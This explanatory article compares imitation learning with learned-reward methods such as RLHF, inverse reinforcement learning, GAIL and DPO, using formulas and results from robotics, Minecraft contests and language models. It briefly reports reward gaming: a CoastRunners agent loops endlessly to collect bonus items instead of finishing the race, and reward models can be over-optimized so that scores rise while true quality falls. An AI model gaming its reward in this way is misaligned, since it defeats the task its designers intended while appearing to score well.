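# When imitation beats learned rewards, and when learned rewards beat imitation

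## What is compared, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

Imitation learning and reward learning are two ways of teaching an AI system a task from human data. In imitation learning, a person or another program performs the task, and training adjusts the system to do what the demonstrator did. In reward learning, people supply evidence about which performances are good, usually by picking the better of two attempts. Engineers fit a scoring function to that evidence and then train the system, by trial and error, to score well. Robotics, games and language modeling use both methods, and developers of chat assistants routinely apply one after the other. Researchers disagree about when each works better, partly because many published comparisons change several things at once.

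### The sequential decision problem

Both methods apply to problems in which each choice changes the situation that the next choice has to deal with. Parallel parking is an everyday case. The *state* is everything that matters at a given moment: the position and angle of the car, the curb, the cars in front and behind. An *action* is a setting of the wheel and pedals. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In a machine it is usually a neural network, and it may give each action a probability instead of picking one outright. If the driver makes a fresh decision every half second and takes twenty seconds to park, the *horizon*, meaning the number of decisions in one attempt, is forty. A *reward* puts a number on how things are going, say +1 for ending up parallel to the curb and −1 for each bumper touched. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the attempt. Osa, Pajarinen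 and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, write the expected return of a policy π as

J(π) = E[ Σ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for the policy with the highest J.

Writing a reply to a question has the same structure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the language model itself. The current state and the action fully determine the next state, because the chosen token is added to the end of the text. The setting provides no reward, as nothing in it corresponds to a touched bumper, and developers have to build a reward or do without.

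### Copying actions

Behavioral cloning (BC) does without. Its data are pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator chose there, and it fits a policy to them by supervised learning, the technique that also trains programs to label photographs. The usual objective is to minimize the log loss:

L(π) = −E[ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the average is over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.1 if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the same procedure applied to a pretrained language model, with example replies as the demonstrations and the loss summed over their tokens.

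Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the learner's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Measured from demonstrator to learner, it becomes very large when the learner gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does. Training therefore tends to spread the learner's probability over the demonstrator's whole range of habits, including the bad ones.

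BC can work with a very small network. Osa and colleagues cite ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University described in 1988. Its network had an input layer of 30 by 32 units and one hidden layer of five, and the system drove across North America. BC's weakness is that the average in the formula covers only states that the demonstrator visited. A trained policy visits its own states, and errors can compound, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely.

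### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard pipeline for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts by collecting comparisons, in which a model produces two replies to the same prompt x and a person marks the better one. Here, A is the preferred reply and B is the rejected one.

Next comes the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced so that it gives a single number for a whole reply. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to the human choices:

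P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The idea behind the formula is that a person perceives the value of each reply with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means minimizing

−E[ log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) ]

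over the comparisons, which is ordinary logistic regression. Only differences between scores enter, so adding a constant to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

A model that gives each reply a single score can fail to fit the pooled choices of many people, even when each person's choices are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three annotators who rank three replies from best to worst. One ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Two of the three annotators prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so no set of single scores can reproduce the majority preferences.

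The last step is RL on the fitted reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model as SFT left it:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The replies y in this average come from the policy under training. The coefficient β sets the price of departure from the reference, and the best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

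With β = 1, if one reply scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 7 times what it is under the reference policy. With β = 0.5, it is about 55 times. The penalty matters because a reward model only estimates quality, and enough optimization can raise the score while true quality falls (reward over-optimization).

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

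A reward can be learned from demonstrations as well as from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the same demonstrations as BC, infers a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior would be close to optimal, and trains a policy on that reward. Zeng and colleagues formulate IRL with the same objective as SFT, plus the single constraint that the policy must be the optimal policy for some reward.

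A practical algorithm alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the reward function to raise the scores of the demonstrations relative to the current policy's own attempts. The second uses RL to train the policy on the adjusted reward. The algorithm in effect treats every demonstration as better than the policy's attempts without anyone having to judge them, which is reasonable only as long as the demonstrations really are better.

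A learned reward may carry over to situations where the recorded actions do not. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers used expert demonstrations to infer a reward for footsteps based on features of the terrain. The robot could then plan footsteps on different terrain, where copying the old ones would have been useless. But many different rewards can explain the same behavior, and Sun and van der Schaar note that the choice among them depends on the assumptions made when inferring the reward.

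### Three choices under one label

IRL already shows that "imitation versus reward" is not a single contrast. It uses demonstrations, like BC, and fits a reward, like RLHF. Three choices hide under the label, and they can vary separately:

- what people supply: actions, or judgments of actions;
- what the training procedure fits to that data: a policy directly, or a reward that then trains a policy;
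- whether training uses on-policy data, meaning behavior that the policy under training generates itself, or a fixed dataset.

SFT and RLHF differ on all three, and several other methods fall in between. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and these corrections join the training set. Offline RL trains on a fixed record of behavior with rewards attached. In rejection sampling, a model produces several outputs per prompt, a judge or checker discards the bad ones, and SFT uses the rest as training data. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model, on either the teacher's outputs or the student's own.

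Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a little algebra. Rearranging the formula for the best policy expresses the reward as β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Inside the Bradley–Terry formula that term cancels, and the comparisons can then train the policy with no separate reward model:

−E[ log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) ) ]

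| Method | What people or a teacher supply | What the data train | Whose behavior training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, SFT | Actions | Policy | Demonstrator's |
| DAgger | Actions, in states the learner reached | Policy | Learner's own |
| IRL | Actions | Reward, then policy | Demonstrator's for the reward; usually the learner's own as well |
| RLHF | Judgments | Reward, then policy | Learner's own in the RL step |
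| DPO, usual form | Judgments | Policy | Fixed dataset |
| Offline RL | Recorded actions with rewards attached | Policy, often by way of estimated returns | Fixed dataset |
| Rejection sampling | Judgments, or a checking rule | Policy | Learner's own if it produced the samples, otherwise another model's |
| Distillation on teacher outputs | Teacher's actions | Policy | Teacher's |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probabilities for each token | Policy | Learner's own |

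For language models, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the last column as the most important, because it determines which states the model trains on and which of its own errors training can address. By that measure, DPO in its usual form is closer to SFT than to RLHF, although it uses the same comparisons as RLHF.

Whether a method copies a teacher or optimizes a reward can depend on the direction of the KL divergence in its loss. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) consider a student that learns, without human judgments, to match a teacher's probabilities one token at a time. If the loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student, the gradient is the same as in SFT. If the direction is reversed, the gradient is the same as in RL with a reward at every token, equal to the log of the teacher's probability minus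 the log of the student's.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model to comparisons and running RL on it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and optimization is exact. The reward model adds no information about what people want beyond what the comparisons contain. The result holds however few the comparisons are and however poorly they cover the possible replies, so a shortage of data cannot by itself explain why RLHF beats DPO where it does. The cause must be a departure from the theorem's assumptions, such as inexact optimization or a reward model that in effect searches a simpler set of functions than the policy does.

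### Learned and programmed rewards

As Osa and colleagues observe, Atari games and Go come with a score, while driving and knot-tying are easy to demonstrate but hard to score. A *programmed reward* is computed by a rule: the game score, a simulator's test of whether the robot placed the cup on the shelf, or a check of a mathematical answer against the known solution. A *learned reward* is a function fitted to human data. The literature often merges the two. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the reward in RL as "either manually specified or learned from data". Sun and van der Schaar count even rule-based rewards for mathematics as data-driven, arguing that no oracle for mathematical correctness exists. That view is defensible as philosophy, but the two kinds of reward differ in practice. A checker that compares an answer with a stored solution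 does not drift as the policy changes, whereas a fitted reward model can be wrong about outputs unlike any that people compared.

The difference affects how to read much of the evidence for RL. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from 2025, were trained on mathematics and code mainly with rewards from verifiers. In one reproduction of that work, described by Zeng and colleagues, each reply received +1 or −1 for its format. The answer received +2 if it matched the solution, −1.5 if it did not fully match, and −2 if it was missing or unreadable. When RL with rewards of this kind beats SFT, the result shows what on-policy training can achieve with an accurate reward, but not whether a reward fitted to human comparisons would have done as well. The same limit applies when RL wins on a video game with the game score as its reward.

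Programmed rewards also have gaps, because a rule covers only what its author thought to measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its replies. Its developers added SFT and preference-based training to fix this.

### What to hold equal

A fair test of imitation against a learned reward gives both methods the same human effort, training data, computation, starting model and care in tuning. Few studies match all five, and a difference in any one of them can be enough to determine which method wins.

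**Human effort.** The number of examples is a poor measure of human effort. In robotics, a judgment can take much less effort than a demonstration. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) rated the physical demand of answering preference queries at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who guided a robot arm by hand rated theirs at 31.7. With text, the gap can shrink or vanish. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about 419 seconds to choose between two long replies to a difficult query. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) puts the price of a human demonstration at one to two times that of a comparison. Its dollar figures, $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, imply an even smaller advantage for comparisons, and none at the low end. Time is a safer measure than price or count.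 Because sparse labels take less time each than preferences, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares the two by plotting performance against minutes of human feedback. Preferences still performed much better after 20 minutes.

Even when both methods get the same budget, its size can determine which one wins. Raghavendra and colleagues split fixed budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference data on four language tasks, using models of under 10 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture worked best, usually one with more comparisons than demonstrations. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples of which 25% were demonstrations did as well as 20,000 of which 75% were. Training on comparisons alone, without SFT first, did poorly, especially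 in mathematics. The study would therefore have favored imitation if it had tested only 500 examples, and adding preference data if it had tested only 20,000. The preference method was mainly DPO on fixed data, so the study compares training on actions with training on judgments and does not address learned rewards or on-policy training.

**Training data.** In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the well-known finding quoted in the title by giving SFT as much training data as RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower. But RL had trained on eight attempts per problem. When SFT received as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000,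 it nearly matched RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, raised SFT to RL's level or above. SFT also beat RL when trained on a matched dataset with 90 percent of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

This is strong evidence that the earlier contrast owed much to the amount of data, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because most of the best demonstrations came from a model already trained with RL, and the matched budget doesn't count the training of that model. The experiments also used an answer checker as the reward, so they don't show how SFT would compare with RL on a learned reward.

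**Computation.** On-policy training has to generate new behavior, while a fixed dataset can be reused. In the distillation experiments of Zhao and colleagues, students that trained on their own outputs scored 1.8 points higher on average than students that trained on the teacher's, given the same number of training steps. Given the same amount of arithmetic, students that trained on the teacher's outputs could do better. In one setting, reusing the teacher's stored outputs let students reach 38 to 40 percent on a mathematics benchmark with much less computation. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures how much a method gains per training step and the second how much it gains per unit of computation.

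*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in a simplified mathematical model. The learner makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each one, and RL gives a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each one right, only one attempt in 64 earns a reward, so RL makes little progress at first, and SFT alone works best when compute is scarce. Noisier labels shift the best allocation of compute toward RL. But the model adds noise only to the SFT labels and leaves the reward exact, so its result applies more readily to programmed rewards than to learned ones.

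**Starting model.** RLHF normally begins from a model that has already had SFT, so claims that "RLHF beats SFT" are often based on comparing SFT alone with SFT plus more human data and training. This comparison shows that the extra stage helped, but not that it helped more than spending the same money on more or better demonstrations would have.

**Tuning.** RL has more settings to get wrong than imitation does. Sun and van der Schaar cite studies in which RLHF beat DPO once researchers had carefully tuned PPO, the most common RL algorithm in this work, and note that PPO is hard to keep stable in practice. A team with little experience of PPO could run the same comparison in good faith and find that DPO wins.

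In a carefully matched comparison of offline and online training on summarizing forum posts, Swamy and colleagues fitted the reward model and the offline policy to the same preference data, started both from the same SFT model, and used the DPO loss as the optimizer throughout. Better annotations, a better starting point or a better optimizer therefore could not explain a gap between the two kinds of training. The online side still used extra computation to generate and score new summaries. On-policy training requires this computation, so researchers can report the difference but can't remove it by matching the other conditions.

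## The case for imitation

A person who plays Minecraft for one minute at 20 frames per second shows what to do 1,200 times, once per frame. Someone who compares two recordings gives only one judgment, and training has to work out which of the many actions in them led to it. Supporters of imitation start from this difference. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Minecraft play and human ratings, gives a rough measure of it. Players produced 26 million pairs of image and action in 361 hours, or about 72,000 an hour, while judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or about 11 an hour. These figures overstate the advantage of demonstrations, since neighboring frames are nearly identical and the judges also answered further questions and wrote down their reasons, but cloning still gets a separate target for every decision.

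Cloning also needs no exploration. An RL agent learns little about building a waterfall until it happens to build something like one, whereas a cloned policy learns from recordings of finished waterfalls. The training target stays fixed, which helps keep training stable. A cloned policy also isn't trained to maximize a score, so it can't learn to inflate one. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that raised its score by looping forever to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

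Supporters concede that cloned policies often fail, but they attribute most of this to too little data or too weak a model. Theoretical work on the log loss has weakened the old worry that errors must compound badly over long tasks. Hou and colleagues also found that SFT nearly matched RL on reasoning problems when it had as many correct solutions as RL. The largest recent tests of the supporters' explanation come from robotics and video games.

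### Robots trained on thousands of hours

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a pair of inexpensive robot arms on recordings of people operating the arms remotely. As part of the project, called ABC, they released 3,553 hours of recordings covering 195 tasks. They used an internal collection of 7,000 hours for their main comparison of designs.

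They tested two families of policy. ABC-DiT is a diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of arm movements that fits the camera images. ABC-VLA is a vision-language-action model, which attaches a small movement generator to Gemma 3, a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model of images and text. Both generate about one second of movement at a time. In the table, "complete" is the share of the task finished under a strict standard, and "progress" gives partial credit for steps such as picking up a plate.

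| Task | ABC-DiT, complete | ABC-DiT, progress | ABC-VLA, complete | ABC-VLA, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw bottles into a bin | 73.5% | 93.1% | 67.3% | 83.0% |
| Load plates into a rack | 23.2% | 74.1% | 30.0% | 75.7% |
| Turn mugs right side up | 2.0% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| Mean | 32.9% | 67.5% | 32.8% | 61.4% |

A mean success rate of one third is far from dependable, and both policies failed with the mugs. The variants that did worse are better evidence for imitation than the averages. With the same data, pretrained model and movement generator, changing only how the model connected to the generator raised ABC-VLA's mean from 0 to 32.8 percent. In the other family, a different image encoder and a better way of feeding its output to the policy raised success with the bottles from 11.8 to 73.5 percent. A team that had tried only the weaker designs could easily have concluded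 that cloning does not work on these tasks.

More pretraining data helped as well. Allshire and colleagues trained separate policies for four delicate tasks: taking a credit card out of a wallet, sorting LEGO bricks, capping a pen and unscrewing a bottle. On all four, policies pretrained on 7,000 hours did better than those pretrained on the 3,500 public hours, which did better than those trained from scratch.

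Cloning copies demonstrators' bad habits, but labeling demonstrations by operator can limit the damage. In a T-shirt folding experiment, Allshire and colleagues included the human operator's identity in the prompt during training. The policy then finished 8 of 10 trials when prompted with the name of a proficient operator, and 5 of 10 with the name of a less proficient one. A policy trained only on the proficient operator's recordings finished 2 of 10. Ten trials per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that mediocre demonstrations are worth keeping if they are labeled by operator.

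Folding a cardboard box was harder. The pretrained ABC-DiT never succeeded, and ten more hours of recordings, made under a stricter procedure, raised performance to only 24 percent. The policy had learned the order of the steps but could not make the small corrections between them. Allshire and colleagues then used DAgger: they let the policy run, took over when it struggled, and trained on the result. Each round needed only 1 to 1.5 hours of data, and the human share of it fell from about 30 percent in the first round to 15 percent in the second. DAgger is still imitation, but it requires collecting new data as the policy runs. They leave RL fine-tuning to future research, so it is unknown whether RL would have fixed the same errors more efficiently.

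### Games learned from recordings

Commercial video games rarely have an interface that lets an outside program read the score, so RL needs engineering for each game. Recordings of play are plentiful, but they usually lack the player's inputs. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used videos that do show the inputs, because their creators display a picture of their gamepad on screen with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a network to read these pictures, which it did correctly for 96 percent of button frames. They collected 71,000 hours of video, but a policy trained on all of it did nothing too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

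The resulting policy has 500 million parameters and predicts the next 16 actions from a single frame. Magne and colleagues tested it on 30 tasks in ten games, without tuning it to any of them. It completed a fair share of the tasks, and did about as well on levels newly generated for each attempt as on fixed levels it might have memorized. They also left one game out of pretraining, then trained on a limited amount of play from that game. Compared with training from scratch, starting from the pretrained policy raised the completion rate by a relative 10 percent on average, and by up to 52 percent on some kinds of task when only 30 hours of play were available. A relative gain of 52 percent could mean going from 25 to 38 successes in 100.

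A more basic objection to cloning is that a policy can predict the demonstrator's actions from the wrong cues, a problem known as causal confusion. Players hold keys down for many frames, so the previous action predicts the next one very well, and a network can learn to repeat it without using what is on the screen. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Pixels to Play*. Their policy did well on recorded data but played badly until they removed its past actions from its input. It then reached the level of a novice. Allshire and colleagues had a related problem, which was that the loss on held-out demonstrations did not reliably predict how well their robots performed.

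Hiding the past also removes information that a player sometimes needs, so a solution through scale would be preferable. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, using more than 8,300 hours of human play. They began with a simple problem in which they could separate the true cause of an action from a misleading cue. For some types of causal reasoning, more data and deeper networks made the policy rely more on the true cause. They found similar trends in game-playing models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, the best of which played several 3D games at a level competitive with people.

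This is the best support for the claim that cloning's failures shrink with scale, because this failure had seemed built into the method. But if a misleading cue accompanies the true cause in every demonstration, more demonstrations of the same kind cannot separate the two.

Some developers train game agents by cloning alone, and others add RL. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a policy trained only by cloning, on just 150 hours of synthetic play in Minecraft and Roblox. *Player-1* (2026) also starts with cloning on synthetic play, but adds 200 steps of RL across sixteen game environments.

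ABC and NitroGen compare cloned policies with other cloned policies, and Yue and Salia's team varied the amount of data and the model size rather than the kind of feedback. All three studies therefore support the claim that cloning improves with scale, but they cannot show whether the policies would have improved more if people had spent the same hours judging attempts.

### The Minecraft contests

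Imitation and learned rewards did compete directly in the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, which set four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, build a waterfall and photograph it, pen up a pair of farm animals, and build a house that matches its village. A reward for a scenic waterfall is hard to write, so the organizers supplied demonstrations and a short description of each task. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt. A rating system turned their choices into scores, which were rescaled so that the average agent in each contest scored about zero, so scores from different years are not comparable.

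In 2021 the organizers' cloning baseline scored −0.21, and three teams finished well ahead of it. KAIROS scored 0.67 with hand-written behaviors and a cloned policy for moving around. Obsidian scored 0.61 with IQ-Learn, an IRL algorithm that learned from the demonstrations and from its own play. Obsidian's result counts against plain cloning, although its policy also had a memory of earlier frames, which helped considerably with the waterfall.

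The third team, NotYourRL, tried a learned reward but scored 0.55 with a network trained by imitation. It fitted a reward model to comparisons labeled by a program, which always preferred human clips to the agent's and later clips to earlier ones. Shah and colleagues report that the reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the imitation network instead. Such labels may be easy to predict but carry little information about the task, so this result is weak evidence about rewards learned from real human judgments.

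The 2022 contest gave everyone a stronger start. Its baseline used cloning to fine-tune VPT, a Minecraft model that Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, had trained on online videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the scores:

| Agent | Approach | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
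| Human 2 | Expert player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | Expert player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image detectors and a cloned policy | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Cloning with extra weight on rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
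| Baseline | Cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a learned preference reward | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Aimed for a learned preference reward | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The top three teams all built on the demonstrations, and the two teams that pursued a preference reward finished slightly below the cloning baseline. But neither was a clean test of a learned reward. KAIROS trained its agent with a mixture of IQ-Learn on the demonstrations, RL on a reward fitted to human preferences, and a penalty for straying from what cloning would do. KABasalt planned to fit a reward to preferences after a phase of imitation, but it spent much of its effort making VPT run with existing RL software. Milani and colleagues describe the team's aim but don't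 say whether a learned reward shaped the agent it submitted.

The differences are also tiny, so the result is best read as a tie. KAIROS beat the baseline on the cave and house tasks and lost on the other two, and judges called 28 to 44 percent of comparisons a draw, depending on the task.

The rules favored methods that need little computation. The organizers retrained the finalists' agents on one NVIDIA K80, a graphics processor introduced in 2014, and allowed at most four days of training and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Cloning could use hundreds of hours of existing demonstrations, while a preference method had to generate new play, collect judgments and run RL within the same four days.

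GoUp's victory is not clear evidence for cloning either, because its system used a cloned policy to move around until a detector recognized a suitable place, and then ran scripts. Hard-coded routines built the house's pillars, walls and doors. GoUp led by the widest margins on the house and the waterfall, and lost to UniTeam on finding a cave, which is mostly moving and looking. Both human players were far ahead of every program.

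Members of the KAIROS team later ran a closer comparison. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) recorded 25 demonstrations of chopping trees in Minecraft and gave them to several methods. The task ended at four logs. Their own method, DIP-RL, fitted a reward by treating every demonstration as better than the agent's attempts. Its best episode reached four logs, and cloning did worse. Both methods had the same human data, but DIP-RL also practiced in the game for 800,000 steps, while cloning had no practice. DIP-RL's score also comes from its best training episode, while cloning was evaluated only after training.

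The comparison also included ordinary RL trained on the true log count, without demonstrations. Its best episode was about as good as cloning's, and DIP-RL collected about two and a half times as many logs per episode, which supports the claim that demonstrations spare an agent much of the search. Another method, SQIL, fits no reward model and assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to each of the agent's own steps. It averaged 13.8 percent more logs per episode than DIP-RL, so DIP-RL's advantage over cloning may have come from practice in the game rather than from the fitted reward.

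## The case for learned rewards

Advocates of learned rewards argue that a reward is often a shorter description of a task than a policy. A reward for parallel parking only has to specify that the car ends up parallel to the curb and touches nothing, while a policy needs a setting of the wheel and pedals for every position the car might be in. Advocates also argue that a reward remains valid when the car or the street changes, and that people can judge behavior they could never perform. Even when demonstrations exist, they expect better results from turning the demonstrations into a reward and training a policy on that reward than from copying them.

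### A shorter description of the task

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the field of RL rests on the assumption that the reward is a more succinct and transferable definition of a task than the policy. If that is right, a teacher should convey the reward to the learner rather than the policy.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a method with a guarantee. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed, lane and collisions. Let w be the list of weights, with length at most 1, and let μ(π) be the average total of each feature over an attempt by policy π. Then

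J(π) = w · μ(π), and so | J(π) − J(π_E) | ≤ ‖ μ(π) − μ(π_E) ‖

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals also matches the demonstrator's return, even if it never finds the true weights. A handful of totals can then replace the recorded actions.

The guarantee fails if the demonstrator cares about something the features leave out. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) tested a version of feature matching on simulated robots. On the one-legged Hopper, feature matching scored 3,572 with four demonstrations, about the same as the demonstrator's 3,571. On the four-legged Ant, its best score was −2,052, while the demonstrator scored 4,228 and random actions scored −70.

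A neural network can represent almost any reward without hand-picked features, but the reward is then much less compact. In Ho and Ermon's method, the reward network had the same number and size of hidden layers as the policy network.

A reward doesn't have to be small to transfer, and language models offer some evidence of this. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) fitted reward models to worked solutions and used them to pick the best of 16 answers written by a different language model. The picks beat a random choice in all 18 combinations of reward model and task, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. In 12 of these combinations, the reward model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. However, choosing among finished answers is easier for a reward than guiding training,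 because the policy isn't adapting to the reward's mistakes.

### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

To do a backflip, Hopper has to apply the right force at three joints many times a second. A person would struggle to specify those forces but can easily say which of two clips looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper to do backflips using about 900 such judgments, which took less than an hour of human time.

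The system in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) ran all the steps of RLHF at once. A person compared clips lasting a second or two while the reward network and the policy were still training, so the comparisons covered whatever the policy was currently doing. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience, and the reward network scored the rest. On Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons produced substantial learning in most cases, though often less than RL achieved with the game's own score.

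The backflip is good evidence that training on a learned reward can produce behavior for which no demonstrations exist. It does not show that comparisons work better than demonstrations when both are available. How much easier it is to judge a behavior than to perform it also varies with the task.

### Practice on a reward made from demonstrations

The best-known evidence that demonstrations are more useful for learning a reward than for direct imitation comes from Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a policy together with a second network, the discriminator, which takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the policy and not from the demonstrations. The policy's reward is −log D, so it rises as the pair looks more like the demonstrator's, from 0.1 at D = 0.9 to 0.7 at D = 0.5 and 2.3 at D = 0.1. Like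 other IRL methods, GAIL alternates between updating this reward and training the policy on it. Ho and Ermon did this training in a simulator.

RL counts reward over the whole attempt, so an action that leads away from the demonstrator's usual states also lowers later reward, while the cloning loss treats every recorded pair separately. If GAIL succeeds completely, the policy visits each state and action as often as the demonstrator does, and the discriminator's best output is D = 0.5 everywhere. The final reward is then the same everywhere and contains no information about the task, so GAIL gives little support to the argument that rewards transfer.

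Ho and Ermon took their demonstrations from policies they had trained by RL on the true score. The table gives average scores on six of their nine tasks. "Few" means 4 demonstrations (80 for Humanoid), and "many" means 25 (240 for Humanoid and 18 for Reacher).

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, few | GAIL, few | Cloning, many | GAIL, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
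| Hopper | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On the five walking and running tasks, GAIL outperformed cloning by a wide margin when demonstrations were few. On Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, cloning did better with four demonstrations, and GAIL did worse than random actions, which scored −43.2. Adding a bonus for varied actions raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still far below cloning's. With 18 demonstrations and a larger bonus, GAIL scored −5.0, about the same as cloning.

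### How thinned demonstrations favored GAIL

Each demonstration in these experiments contained only about 50 state-action pairs, although a full attempt at the walking tasks lasts about 1,000 steps. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure of keeping every 20th pair and discarding the rest. Four demonstrations therefore gave cloning about 200 examples instead of 4,000. A real demonstrator produces all 4,000 with the same effort, so the thinning made cloning look worse than it would in practice. Cloning won on Reacher, where an attempt lasts just 50 steps, so 50 pairs make a complete demonstration.

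In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave cloning a single complete demonstration of walking tasks like these. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, it came close to the demonstrator's score. They attribute this to the benchmarks' deterministic physics and nearly fixed starting positions, which keep a good copy near the recorded path. They also cite a proof that, without further interaction, no method can do substantially better than cloning in the worst case, so any general advantage of GAIL must come from its practice in the simulator. Thinning makes that practice more valuable because the policy can discover what happens between the recorded steps.

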